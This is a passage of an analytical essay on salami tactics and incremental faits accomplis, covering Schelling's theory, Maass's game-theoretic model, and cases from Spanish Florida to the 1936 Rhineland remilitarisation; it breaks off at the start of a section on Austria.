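# Salami tactics and incremental faits accomplis in international strategy

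## What salami tactics are, and how small steps wear away a threat

Salami tactics are a way of gaining at a rival's expense through a series of steps, each too small to provoke the response that taking everything at once would have provoked. The name compares this to slicing a salami. Few people will fight over one thin slice, but repeated slicing eventually uses up the sausage. In international politics, the term mostly concerns territory and military position. A state that wants something another state has pledged to defend takes it a little at a time, because seizing it openly would risk war. The standard account is in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the American economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966), and begins with the example of a disobedient child.

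A child whose parents have told him not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. They let it pass because he is not quite "in" the water. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. While they think about that, he begins to wade at the same depth. He goes a little deeper while they decide whether wading is different, and argues that it averages out because he keeps walking back and forth. Before long he is swimming, and his parents are only telling him to stay in sight.

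At no point does the child commit an offence that his parents could easily punish, because it is unclear whether a child with wet feet is "in" the water. His parents also measure each new position against the one they have just accepted, when they should measure it against the dry bank, so the difference always looks tiny. He keeps moving while they hesitate. By the end they are enforcing a much weaker rule without ever having decided to change it.

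### Why every commitment has gaps

A commitment is a pledge, declared or implied, to respond if an opponent does a certain thing. The defender is the state that makes the pledge, and the challenger is the state that wants to change the status quo. Schelling argues that almost all such pledges are vague in their details, and that the challenger exploits this vagueness.

Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had to say what they would do if the Chinese Communists attacked Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast where Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Formosa (Taiwan), had stationed many of his best troops. They announced that the United States might or might not respond, depending on whether the attack looked like part of an assault on Formosa itself. This more or less told the Communists what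 kind of step would be permitted. Schelling points out that if they believed the statement, they only had to design an attack that visibly stopped at Quemoy.

More often the gap exists because nobody can write a pledge that covers every case. Even carefully drafted contracts leave doubtful areas, and even people who guard their rights jealously overlook a minor trespass when suing would cost more than it is worth. Similarly, no government goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An East German official who causes trouble on the Autobahn may really have missed his instructions, and the truck in the wrong lane may have broken down. So each commitment has a threshold of provocation below which the defender does not act, and usually neither side knows exactly where it lies.

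Governments have good reason to overlook such incidents. Many are accidents, and a government that treated each one as an attack would never be at peace. But overlooking them lets a challenger pass off a deliberate act as an accident.

### From probe to precedent

A challenger might stop a convoy or send an aircraft across a border. If the defender resists, the challenger says that the pilot got lost or that a local commander acted without orders. This excuse gives the defender a reason to drop the matter and spares the challenger the embarrassment of backing down. If nobody resists, the challenger does it again on a larger scale, so it can gain much more than it risks. Schelling compares this to a driver who slowly nudges the fenders of a car in his way instead of charging at it. He keeps pushing if the other driver yields, and otherwise he loses only some paint and can blame the chauffeur.

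An unchallenged probe also makes later ones harder to oppose. Schelling compares this to squatters' rights, where a use that the owner tolerates for long enough becomes a claim. A defender that objects to the tenth stopped convoy has to explain why it tolerated the first nine. The commitment now either covers less than it did or takes more to trigger.

Governments sometimes claim that something they lost never mattered, but Schelling doubts that this helps them much. A commitment is useful only because it is hard to get out of, and a state that disowns one casts doubt on the rest. He cites the reply of the Volciani, a people in Spain, when Rome asked them to side with it against Carthage. Rome had recently failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum, which Hannibal destroyed, and the eldest of the Volciani advised the Romans to look for allies somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. Giving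 way on a small step presumably damages the defender's credibility much less than losing a whole town, which is one more reason to let the step go, but the damage can add up just as the steps do.

Salami tactics also make it hard for the defender to decide when to react. If there were a sharp break between minor trespass and major affront, the defender could wait for the challenger to cross it. Where activity runs along a continuous scale, the challenger can begin below the threshold and increase "by imperceptible degrees", in Schelling's phrase. Violations of a truce, for example, can grow larger month by month without any single one being enough to provoke a response. The defender has no reason to act today that it did not have yesterday. A sudden attack would provide one, along with a date and an event that a government could present to its public and allies, so the challenger deliberately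 avoids such an attack.

One remedy is to leave the attacker no small steps to take. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) imagines the Soviet Union swallowing West Berlin through military advisers, training tanks and border incidents, each with a ready excuse. He then explains that American troops in Europe were a tripwire, a force placed so that an attack must hit it and draw in its country. They could not have won a land war against the Red Army. But to get past them, the Soviets would have had to come in such strength that nobody could mistake the purpose, and the deaths of tens of thousands of Americans would have left Washington almost no choice but to respond. Slantchev says that this worked in Europe but not elsewhere. The claim about Europe is hard to prove. Schelling himself grants that nobody can be sure NATO kept the Soviets out of Western Europe,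 since a state doesn't have to explain why it didn't attack.

Gradual pressure works for defenders as well. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and the French announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would get no more until it left the valley, and it left. The French had committed themselves to resist force, but a halt in supplies does very little harm on the first day and only slightly more on the second, so the pressure never reached the level at which their threat applied. Taking territory in small slices gets round a commitment in the same way.

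### When the tactic fails

Schelling notes that the tactic sometimes fails. He suggests that the Korean War may have begun as a low-level incident that its planners hoped would stay below the American threshold for responding. In Cuba, the Soviets kept increasing the provocation for a long time, either unaware that American tolerance had a limit or hoping that the Americans would get used to it. Vagueness about the threshold invites a probe, but it can also make the probe fail, because the challenger does not know where the threshold is either.

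Schelling's odd advice to defenders is therefore to earn a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", by sometimes reacting hard when they have no need to. They cannot earn one for honouring their commitments in every detail, because the details are unclear. He writes that if a defender cannot set up reliable tripwires, an occasional booby trap placed at random may serve some of the same purpose, because a challenger who has met one will be less tempted by loopholes.

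The logic is sound as far as it goes, but Schelling offers no case in which a defender did this and the probing stopped. It also fits poorly with his earlier point in the same chapter that a government obliged to look responsible can hardly keep up an appearance of impetuosity forever. The defender would still face the difficulty that made the small step attractive in the first place. It would have to justify a harsh reaction to a trivial incident, quite possibly a real accident, to allies who never thought the incident worth a fight.

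### Deterrence, compellence and the completed step

Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting an action, from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act, for example to withdraw. Much of what makes salami tactics effective comes from this difference.

Deterring someone differs from forcing him to act mainly in who has to move. A driver parked across the road can deter others by sitting still, because anyone who wants to get through must decide whether to crash into him. A driver who wants the parked car out of the way is in a far worse position, because threatening to crash is not enough. He has to drive so fast that he can no longer stop, and then hope that the other driver starts his engine in time.

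Compellence is harder in other ways too. A deterrent threat can stand for years without a timetable, but a demand to withdraw needs a deadline, or the other side puts off complying. Slantchev criticizes Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, for saying during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that he would wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over, because the Soviets could have stalled until their missiles were ready to fire. "Stop where you are" is also clearer than "go back", which raises the question of how far, and a state that does go back wants to be sure that a second demand will not follow. Everyone can see that state retreat, whereas a state that is deterred never has to admit that it was tempted.

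Before the challenger takes a step, the defender can rely on deterrence, because it has drawn its line and the challenger would have to start the trouble. Once the step is complete, the challenger's soldiers or missiles can simply stay in place, and the defender must make the next move, with all the handicaps of compellence. In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's description of this reversal, in which the "former defender is now the potential challenger". The challenger, meanwhile, has avoided compellence, because it didn't have to frighten the defender into handing over the same gain.

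Cuba shows how awkward it is, even for a very strong defender, to have to make the next move. The United States had warned against installing weapons there, but part of the warning was unclear or the Soviets did not believe it. By the time President Kennedy decided to resist, the missiles were on the island and he had to make the next overt move. He needed a measure that would hurt if the Soviets refused to comply, do little damage if they complied quickly, and leave the following decision to them. The naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, came close to meeting these requirements. It could not remove the missiles, but once the ships were in position they could wait, and the Soviets had to choose between a collision and turning their freighters round. Schelling says that the United States found such a measure "by good fortune". A defender facing a less dramatic step, such as a new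 guard post a mile over the line, may find no equivalent.

Schelling does allow that when an advance takes time, the defender can resist after it has begun and so discourage the rest. If the forbidden act happens all at once and nobody can undo it, deterrence has failed for good. Even a losing fight can help deter later advances if it inflicts such heavy losses that the challenger does not want another gain like it; Schelling mentions the Finns as proof that this still works. A series of steps therefore gives the defender repeated chances to deter the next one, but each time from a worse position and just after the challenger has seen it fail to carry out its threat.

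### Rákosi and the sausage

The phrase is usually traced to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi in the late 1940s, whom Maass describes as "cutting them off like slices of salami". The recorded speech, however, dates from 29 February 1952, when Rákosi told a party training course how the Communists had forced the Smallholders' Party to expel its own members a few at a time. The Smallholders had won 56 per cent of the vote in 1945, against the Communists' 17. The condensed English version of Rákosi (1952), in *How we took over Hungary*, reads "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'". *Salami and Reparations* translates the line as "In those days this was called 'salami tactics'", which is closer to the Hungarian and does not have Rákosi claim to have coined the phrase. The joke was circulating by 1947. Popik's web entry, also titled *Salami Tactics*, reproduces an Oxford English Dictionary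 quotation from *Time* magazine of 9 June that year, in which people in Budapest remark that Rákosi "has eaten the last of the salami". The well-known wording "thin slice after thin slice" comes from *Hungary*, *Time*'s report on the speech, and appears neither in the condensed translation nor in the Hungarian passage where Rákosi describes the tactic.

Rákosi's method was close to what Schelling later described between states. By his account, the Communists weighed the likely reaction before each demand and began with modest ones, so that their opponents would have no reason to unite. They asked for government control of the banks before asking for state ownership, and they nationalised industry in four or five phases over several years. But he also says that they took full control of the state security service from the first day, and that none of it would have been possible without the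 Soviet army. Rákosi was describing his own side's victory and may have made events seem more orderly than they were. According to the summary accompanying an online extract from the historian Mark Mazower's *Dark Continent* (1998), titled *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, Mazower thinks commentators later imposed the pattern on a much more muddled and opportunistic process.

### What counts as salami tactics

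For decades, writers on strategy used the term "salami tactics" loosely, recognizing cases without precisely defining them. Maass tries to define the term as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. His concept has four features.

Salami tactics take place within a rivalry, a sustained competition in which each party counts the other's gain as its own loss. Small changes matter in a rivalry because of what they may lead to. The challenger makes these changes by fait accompli, deliberately altering the existing state of affairs without the defender's consent and leaving the defender to accept the change or try to reverse it. The change may be a longer patrol route, a new fortification or an occupied piece of land. The defender dislikes each loss but has good reason to leave it alone, because it is too small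 to be worth reversing. Maass models this choice formally. The challenger may then repeat the tactic.

Maass's defender may see clearly what it has lost. Schelling's child, by contrast, relies on nobody being sure that anything has happened, and the probing state in Schelling's account can always disown the probe. A challenger wants steps that are both easy to disown and hard to reverse, but steps that are easy to disown tend to be easy to reverse. A government can say it sent a patrol by mistake and bring it home, but it can hardly say it built a fortress by mistake. A careful challenger would probably send the patrol first and build later, once it knows that nobody will object.

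Maass's features distinguish salami tactics from some related concepts. A state using open coercion makes a demand and, like an armed robber, needs its victim to hand something over, whereas a fait accompli is closer to picking a pocket. The gray zone, a term also common in this literature, covers coercive activity that is more than ordinary diplomacy and less than open armed attack. It describes a range of means rather than a pattern of gains, so a cyber attack can fall in the gray zone without leaving the attacker in possession of anything. Maass thinks the category is too broad to give governments much guidance, and he seems right when it comes to working out how a defender should answer a particular step.

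Salami tactics are harder to distinguish from a single seizure. Maass excludes isolated episodes, such as China's recovery of Hong Kong and Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh, though the second is an odd example given how long Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over the place. He also insists that salami tactics are a policy and not an outcome, so a challenger whose first step fails, and who never takes a second, was still using them if it had further gains in view. A state that takes each opening as it comes, without a plan, also qualifies, so the muddle Mazower describes would not by itself rule Hungary out. On this definition, a first slice and a one-off seizure can look the same at the time. They differ in what the challenger hopes to do next, which the defender doesn't know when deciding whether to respond.

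## Why accepting each step can be rational, with Spanish Florida as the example

Maass argues that a small loss is often not worth reversing, even though accepting it can make a defender look timid or short-sighted. In *Salami Tactics* he uses a simple game-theoretic model to work out when this is true. Such a model describes a conflict mathematically and assumes that each side chooses the action it expects to bring it the best outcome, given what the other side will do.

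### The two decisions

The challenger moves first and either takes a step or leaves things as they are. If it takes the step, the defender either accepts the result or retaliates. Retaliation here means any response that hurts the challenger and might undo the step, including sanctions and war. The model has eight quantities. The probabilities run from 0 to 1, and the other quantities share one scale of value.

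| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | what the defender loses, and the challenger gains, by this step |
| x | the further losses the defender expects if the step stands |
| y | the further gains the challenger expects if the step stands |
| r | what retaliating costs the defender |
| v | the probability that retaliation reverses the step |
| c | what taking the step costs the challenger |
| u | the punishment that retaliation inflicts on the challenger |
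| p | the probability that the defender accepts |

(Maass writes x and y as a single letter with two subscripts.)

A defender that accepts the step loses i + x. A defender that retaliates pays r whatever happens, and if the retaliation fails, which has probability 1 − v, it loses i + x as well. Accepting is therefore better when

i + x < r + (1 − v)(i + x),

which simplifies to

**r > v(i + x).**

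The right-hand side is what the defender can expect to save by retaliating. If that is less than the cost, the defender should accept the step.

The challenger's sum is a little longer. If the defender accepts, the challenger comes out ahead by i + y − c. If the defender retaliates, the challenger also suffers u and keeps its gains only if the retaliation fails, so it expects (1 − v)(i + y) − c − u. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities, p and 1 − p, the step is worth taking when

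**[1 − v(1 − p)](i + y) > c + (1 − p)u.**

The term in square brackets is the probability that the challenger keeps its gains, which it loses only if the defender retaliates and succeeds. If the challenger is sure the defender will accept the step, it needs only i + y > c. If it is sure the defender will retaliate, it needs (1 − v)(i + y) > c + u, which can still hold if the prize is valuable and hard to take back. Maass explains Russia's annexation of Crimea as an example of the second case, in which Russia expected sanctions and acted anyway.

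Maass uses the two inequalities to derive five conditions that favour salami tactics. The defender finds retaliation burdensome, has little chance of reversing the step, and does not much fear further losses. The challenger gives up little by taking the step and expects more gains to follow. A challenger with large ambitions therefore benefits when the defender believes they are small, which gives it a good reason to present every step as the last.

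The size of the step is not one of the five conditions, because Maass makes smallness part of the definition. But rewriting the defender's inequality as i < r/v − x gives an upper limit on the step the defender will accept. This limit falls by exactly as much as the defender's fear of later losses, x, rises, so a widely trusted challenger can take a larger step than one with a bad record.

For a challenger that expects acceptance, Maass also combines the two conditions into the single inequality r > v(c + x − y). This follows because a step worth taking must have i > c − y, so c − y can stand in for i in the defender's condition. The combined inequality reflects all five of his conditions, but it can't replace the original two. Because it omits i, it can hold for a step that the defender would resist.

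### Ten steps toward a prize of 100

Maass models a single step and includes everything that might come later in x and y. Extending his rule to a series of steps shows more clearly how a defender can lose everything through decisions that each make sense. The extension is not his, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the challenger can take it in ten steps of 10. The defender loses 30 whenever it retaliates, and retaliation works half the time, so r = 30 and v = 0.5. Successful retaliation reverses the latest step and prevents the rest, but the defender cannot recover steps it has already accepted.

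If the challenger seizes everything at once, retaliation saves an expected 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than 30, so the defender resists. If the challenger takes 10 and the defender considers that step alone, retaliation saves an expected 5, which is less than 30, so the defender accepts.

A sensible defender would also consider what comes next. Let q be its estimate, at each step, of the probability that the challenger will go on to take all the rest. Otherwise the challenger stops. At the first step 90 would remain, so x = 90q, and resisting pays when 0.5(10 + 90q) > 30. That requires q to be above 0.56. The same calculation for later steps gives this:

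| Step | Already lost | Still at stake, including this step | Resisting pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 0.83 |
| 5 and later | 40 or more | 60 or less | never |

The defender needs stronger proof of the challenger's intentions at each step, because less remains to be saved. At step five it only breaks even by resisting, and only if it is certain that it will otherwise lose everything. After that, it would lose more by resisting than it could save. Each step is also evidence of the challenger's intentions, so q should rise. The challenger benefits if it can keep q from rising as fast as the figures in the last column, for instance by giving a new and plausible reason for each step. Once it has taken 40, it no longer needs to slice and could take the remaining 60 at once.

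Maass's combined inequality isn't enough by itself. Using the same numbers, suppose the first step costs the challenger 2 and both sides are sure that the challenger will go on to take the other 90. Then v(c + x − y) is 0.5 × 2 = 1, far below 30, so the combined inequality holds. But the defender still resists, because it expects to save 50 by doing so.

Keeping r and v fixed simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out a good deal. The most important assumption is that the defender loses as much by resisting a small step as by resisting a large one. If the defender had a response that meant a loss of less than 5 and still worked half the time, it should use it against every step, and the tactic would fail. Salami tactics therefore need every useful response to carry some minimum loss. Between armed rivals, the risk of a major war often sets that minimum, because even a scuffle over a guard post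 might lead to one.

The value of v would also change before long. It could fall if the challenger fortified what it had taken or used it as a base for the next step. If v fell to 0.4 by the third step, the defender would resist only if q were above 0.93, compared with 0.71 in the table. If the defender used the time to rearm, v would rise and this threshold would fall.

The model also assumes that a fight the defender loses does nothing to deter later steps. In Maass's formula, retaliation that fails to reverse the step leaves x as large as before, although a hard-won victory might well discourage the challenger from going further. If resistance at step one always prevented later steps, whether or not it recovered the first 10, the required q would fall from 0.56 to 0.28. The required q therefore depends on how a failed fight would affect the challenger, which a government can hardly know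 in advance.

The usual case against appeasement is that giving way to one challenger encourages others. Economists have modelled this with a chain store that fights the first competitor to enter one of its markets so that later ones will stay out. Treisman (2004) argues that the resulting presumption against appeasement is far too strong. A defender facing several challengers may want a reputation for fighting, but the soldiers it sends to one place are not available for another. Spain had this problem when the United States began taking Florida.

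### Florida, 1810–1819

Spain and the United States competed for the land around the Gulf of Mexico. American farmers shipped their goods down rivers whose mouths Spain controlled, and Thomas Jefferson tried to buy New Orleans and Florida in 1802. He got New Orleans as part of the Louisiana Purchase from France, but Florida remained Spanish. It consisted of West Florida, which reached along the Gulf coast as far as Baton Rouge, and East Florida, which was mostly the peninsula.

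*Salami Tactics* recounts the American steps, which took place over about eight years. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the district. In March 1812 another agent, George Mathews, led 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves Patriots, in seizing Amelia Island and its town of Fernandina, just below the Georgia border. Madison disowned them when Britain protested. In April 1813 American forces took Mobile without a fight.

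Spain had regained Amelia Island by 1817, when a Scottish adventurer, Gregor MacGregor, captured it and proclaimed a republic. A French privateer took over after MacGregor's men left, and President James Monroe sent troops to expel him. The following spring General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than a thousand men to fight the Seminoles, and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. He ordered its capture too, but Monroe stopped him. In 1819 Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida.

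Retaliation would have been ruinous for Spain. It had fought a civil war from 1808 to 1813 between supporters of King Ferdinand VII and of Joseph Bonaparte. Rebels were also breaking up its American empire, with victories in Buenos Aires, New Granada, Venezuela and Chile in 1816 and 1817. Spain hoped for help from the other European monarchies, but Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, persuaded them in October 1818 to deny it military aid. Two months later John Quincy Adams, Monroe's Secretary of State, threatened to recognize the rebel republics, which made r far larger than Florida's value to Spain.

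Spain's chance of recovering lost ground was also poor. A handful of badly defended forts held the whole territory, and in 1810 the governor of West Florida offered to hand over his province if help did not arrive. The Americans made restoration harder each time. Madison publicly disowned the Patriots but told the governor of Georgia not to force them to return the country to Spain. Adams later warned the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that if they did not settle soon "Spain would not have the possession of Florida to give us".

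The steps required very little from the Americans. Madison began with one man in West Florida, and Mathews was one agent with fewer than a hundred followers. Jackson's campaign required the most, but the garrisons at St. Marks and Pensacola gave up their forts without fighting.

Evidence for the condition about Spanish fears is harder to find. American presidents did try to calm those fears by blaming private adventurers and disobedient officers, and by claiming a right of self-defence against raids from a territory that Spain could not police. Monroe rebuked Jackson strongly enough to convince Onís that the general had acted without orders. In 1816, Madison instructed his minister in Madrid to offer a boundary at the Sabine River, on the edge of Texas, in exchange for East Florida. But three presidents in a row had openly wanted Florida, so Spain can hardly have thought that the United States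 would stop at Baton Rouge or Mobile. Reassurance about Texas mattered more, and Spain made a firm boundary its main demand in the final negotiations.

Spain was too weak to benefit from knowing whether to believe the Americans. When v is close to zero, so is v(i + x), however large x is, so a defender that can't reverse anything gains nothing from accurately estimating what the challenger will do next. The case therefore fits Maass's model but tells us little about whether successful deception makes salami tactics work.

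The Americans did expect further gains. Madison told both Wykoff and Mathews to begin in West Florida and then move on to East Florida. The United States renounced any claim to Texas in the 1819 treaty. But by 1825 Mexico had replaced Spain as the neighbour, and Adams, now president, told his minister there to raise the possibility of moving the border further west. The United States later annexed everything from Texas to California.

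Maass calls Florida a textbook case, and all five conditions are present to some degree. But it is a weak test because he chose cases in which a state had used salami tactics and which closely fitted the model's assumptions. He leaves cases in which states did not use them to later research. Florida therefore illustrates the conditions but doesn't show that they distinguish cases where states use the tactic from cases where they don't.

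The case also poses a problem for a two-player model, which doesn't explain why the Americans moved in small steps. If Spain was too weak to reverse even those, it was too weak to resist a seizure of the whole territory, and by Maass's inequality it should have accepted that as well. Much of the explanation probably lies outside Spain. Britain's protest made Madison disown the Amelia Island expedition, and nobody could be sure before 1818 that Britain would stay out. At home, a proposal to seize Florida during the War of 1812 narrowly failed in the Senate because of sectional opposition, and Congress authorized only the capture of Mobile. Small steps limited opposition from Britain and the Senate, which may have mattered more than limiting opposition from Spain.

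### Not knowing what the challenger wants

Maass represents the defender's uncertainty as a single number, x, and has the defender decide once. In Powell's (1996) *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, the defender can change its mind later. It is a declining state facing a rising one, and Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. If the rising state has limited aims, the declining state would rather meet them than fight. If the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight, and do so early, because it is getting weaker. But it does not know which kind of state it faces. Standing firm early lets it fight from a stronger position but increases the risk of an unnecessary war. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

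The ten-step example shows why the first step is safer for the challenger when the defender can resist later. Suppose the challenger wants either the first 10 or all 100, so a second step would reveal that it wants all 100. A defender that resists immediately expects to lose 35 + 45q, including losses from retaliating. If it waits and resists only after a second step, it expects to lose 10 + 75q. Resisting immediately is better only if q is above 0.83. Under Maass's rule, which compares resisting now with never resisting, the threshold was 0.56.

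Powell also considers that waiting may weaken the defender, which favors resisting sooner. If waiting cut the defender's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, the q required to justify resisting now would fall from 0.83 to 0.64. A declining defender should be more suspicious than a stable one, though it may still have good reason to wait.

Powell's account fits Spain in one respect, since Spain was losing power for reasons that had little to do with Florida. But weakness held Spain back far more than uncertainty about American aims did. Britain in the 1930s is a better case for his argument, because it had far more ability to fight and much better reason to wonder what its rival wanted.

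### When each slice makes the challenger stronger

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), the political scientist James Fearon considers a case with no uncertainty, in which both sides know each other's strength, costs and aims. The defender still concedes land slice by slice, because land is a source of military power and each concession leaves the defender weaker afterward.

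In each period of Fearon's game, one state, the challenger, chooses a new division of the territory and presents it as a fait accompli. The other state, the defender, accepts it or goes to war. War is costly, and the winner gets all the territory from then on. The challenger's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period, because it has not yet had time to use its latest gain. If the defender accepts, the challenger has time to use that gain and starts the next period stronger.

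The challenger therefore takes just enough to leave the defender indifferent between accepting and fighting. A closed formula comes out in the simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory and the defender values each piece of land equally. The challenger then gains, in every period,

**k(1 − δ)²,**

where k is the defender's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period compared with this one. (Fearon writes c₂ for k.) The slice is larger if war is more costly to the defender and smaller if the states care more about the future.

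Suppose holding all the territory for one period is worth 1, the damage a war does to the defender is 1, and δ is 0.9. Each slice is then 1 per cent of the territory, and a defender that starts with half loses everything after 50 periods, without a war or any mistake. If territory had no effect on military strength, the challenger could take 10 per cent at once but would then stop. The defender resists large demands more firmly when they would weaken it later, so the challenger demands less at a time but eventually gets more.

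This result differs from the ten-step example, where a defender certain of losing everything would resist at step one, partly because the slices are smaller. In that example, such a defender expects to lose 80 by resisting now and 85 by waiting for the second step, so waiting adds 5 to its expected loss, half the value of a slice. With slices of 1, waiting would add only half a point. A government that values postponing the damage of a war at more than that will wait, and next year it will face much the same choice. Land already lost also matters differently in Fearon's game, because the defender can win it back in a later war.

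Fearon shows that this process does not always run to the end. The outcome depends on how much a small change in territory alters the odds of winning. If the effect is large, the side that starts ahead gradually eliminates, or nearly eliminates, the other. Even the state making the offers has to give up land if it starts out weak. If the effect is small, the two sides move toward a stable division. For example, if each extra 1 per cent of territory adds only half a percentage point to the chance of winning, and costs and discounting are the same as before, the challenger stops at 70 per cent. By then the defender has lost land faster than strength, so it is dissatisfied enough to fight for what remains.

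War can break out even when both sides have complete information, if the territory can't be divided into small enough pieces. The land may be indivisible, or gaining one piece may abruptly increase a state's military strength. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights and imagines a river that protects each side's capital. Once the challenger is across, it can conquer the rest, and it cannot credibly promise not to. A defender may therefore fight over a strip of riverbank that would be worthless elsewhere. War also requires that one side prefer fighting to living with the current division, which in Fearon's model happens when power is moderately out of balance. When power is roughly even, neither state wants to fight for a change, and when one state is very weak, it gives way.

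In Powell's model, the defender makes concessions because the challenger might be satisfied, so the challenger's intentions matter most, and good information about them could stop the process. Fearon's defender already has full information, so a government would do better to ask how quickly lost territory turns into military power. Fearon also criticizes Powell's earlier 1995 version of the model for fixing the rate of demands and concessions in advance. In Fearon's game, the challenger chooses the size of each slice, and that choice usually avoids war.

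Maass objects that Fearon assumes both sides value the future equally, whereas a challenger and a defender often expect different things from the next few years. He cites Thomas Chadefaux, who found that Fearon's peaceful result no longer holds when the two sides value the future differently. Maass's x and y allow for such a difference, but his model takes both numbers as given. Fearon calculates the later steps but leaves out sanctions and every other response short of total war.

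### Why seize land instead of bargaining for it?

Neither model explains why a challenger would use a fait accompli when it could make a demand instead. In Maass's model, the challenger can only seize something or do nothing. In Fearon's, a seizure and a take-it-or-leave-it offer are the same move, and he finds that the broad pattern holds under many other ways of bargaining, provided both sides can always choose to fight.

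According to *Salami Tactics*, Ahmer Tarar's model in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) gives two reasons to attempt a fait accompli. The first is an information problem, in which the sides do not know enough about each other to settle, and a fait accompli offers an alternative to starting a war or accepting an ultimatum. The second is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot be trusted to keep to a settlement once its position improves, and a fait accompli offers an alternative to bargaining in a crisis.

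Fearon's river example suggests how a commitment problem might lead to a seizure. The defender would refuse to hand over its bank because no promise could stop the challenger from crossing again, and a demand would only prompt the defender to send reinforcements. A sudden seizure requires neither the defender's trust nor its agreement, but it works only if holding the bank helps the challenger immediately. Fearon assumes that the defender can still fight back with the same chance of success as before, whereas Maass expects a careful challenger to reduce that chance before the defender has decided what to do. The advantage of seizing over asking depends largely on which assumption holds in a particular place. Maass's assumption better suits a remote fort that falls in an afternoon.

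Maass criticizes Tarar's model for considering only a single seizure and for giving the defender no way to retaliate short of war. Florida shows why both omissions matter. The Americans offered to buy or exchange land before, between and after their seizures, and each fort that fell left Spain with less to bargain with. Spain finally gave up Florida in a negotiated deal, in which the United States took on up to $5 million of private claims against Spain and accepted the boundary that Spain wanted. Much of what the United States gained from the seizures was a lower price for that deal.

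## Germany from 1936 to 1939 and the steps that Britain and France accepted

Spain could do almost nothing about Florida, but Britain and France had real military power in the 1930s, and France had allies across eastern Europe. They still let Germany take four steps in three years. Adolf Hitler's troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936 and Austria in March 1938. They occupied the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, in October 1938 and Prague in March 1939. Britain and France declared war only after Germany invaded Poland that September.

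Historians can read the British and French cabinet papers and staff estimates from these years, as well as notes of a secret conference at which Hitler described his aims. In more recent cases, outsiders mostly have to guess what a defender believed when it accepted a step. Even with these records, historians still disagree about what Hitler intended and what the British thought they were doing.

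### The Rhineland, March 1936

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed in 1919, barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres east of it. Germany accepted the restriction voluntarily at Locarno in 1925, where Britain and Italy promised to uphold it against a "flagrant violation", a rather vague phrase. The demilitarised zone protected France's eastern allies as well as France, because the French army could march into western Germany with little in its way if Germany attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia.

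On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent about 20,000 soldiers into the demilitarized Rhineland, of whom only some 3,000 crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. He blamed the move on France's new treaty of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union, and on the same day he offered France and Belgium a 25-year non-aggression pact.

French intelligence greatly overestimated the German force, putting it at about 295,000 by counting storm troopers, SS men and armed police as regular soldiers. General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the French army, told ministers that expelling the Germans would take full mobilisation. That meant calling up reservists at great expense, a few weeks before an election, and risking a general war. In Maass's model, r, the cost of retaliating, was therefore very high, partly because the French had miscounted the enemy and had no force ready for a small operation.

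Few people in Britain thought Germany's remilitarisation of the Rhineland was worth fighting over. The Rhineland was German territory, and the Liberal politician Lord Lothian remarked that the Germans were only going into "their own back garden". *When Right Makes Might* (Goddard, 2018) reports that Labour and the Conservatives disagreed about economic sanctions and Locarno, but both wanted to conciliate Germany. Only weeks before the remilitarisation, Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, had suggested giving up the demilitarised zone while Britain could still get something in return, but Hitler sent in troops without offering Britain anything for it.

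After 1939, commentators often said that a firm response in 1936 might have wrecked Hitler's plans. More recent historians stress that public opinion in Britain and France strongly opposed intervention and that neither army was prepared to move in. These views may both be right, since the size of the German force suggests that a French advance had a good chance of making Germany withdraw, but French ministers were relying on an estimate more than ten times the actual number.

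Germany also needed time to make the Rhineland militarily useful. In November 1937 the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, stressed to Hitler that the western fortifications were still of insignificant value and that the four motorised divisions meant for the west could hardly move. Hitler's military adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach (1937), recorded this in *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*. So France could still have attacked twenty months after Germany remilitarised the Rhineland, but it would have been starting a war over something it had already accepted.

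### Austria and the Sudetenland, 1938

Austrian Nazis had already tried to bring about a union with Germany in July 1934, when they murdered the chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss. Hitler backed down after the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini, who regarded Austria as part of his sphere of influence, moved several divisions to the Brenner Pass and threatened war if Germany invaded.

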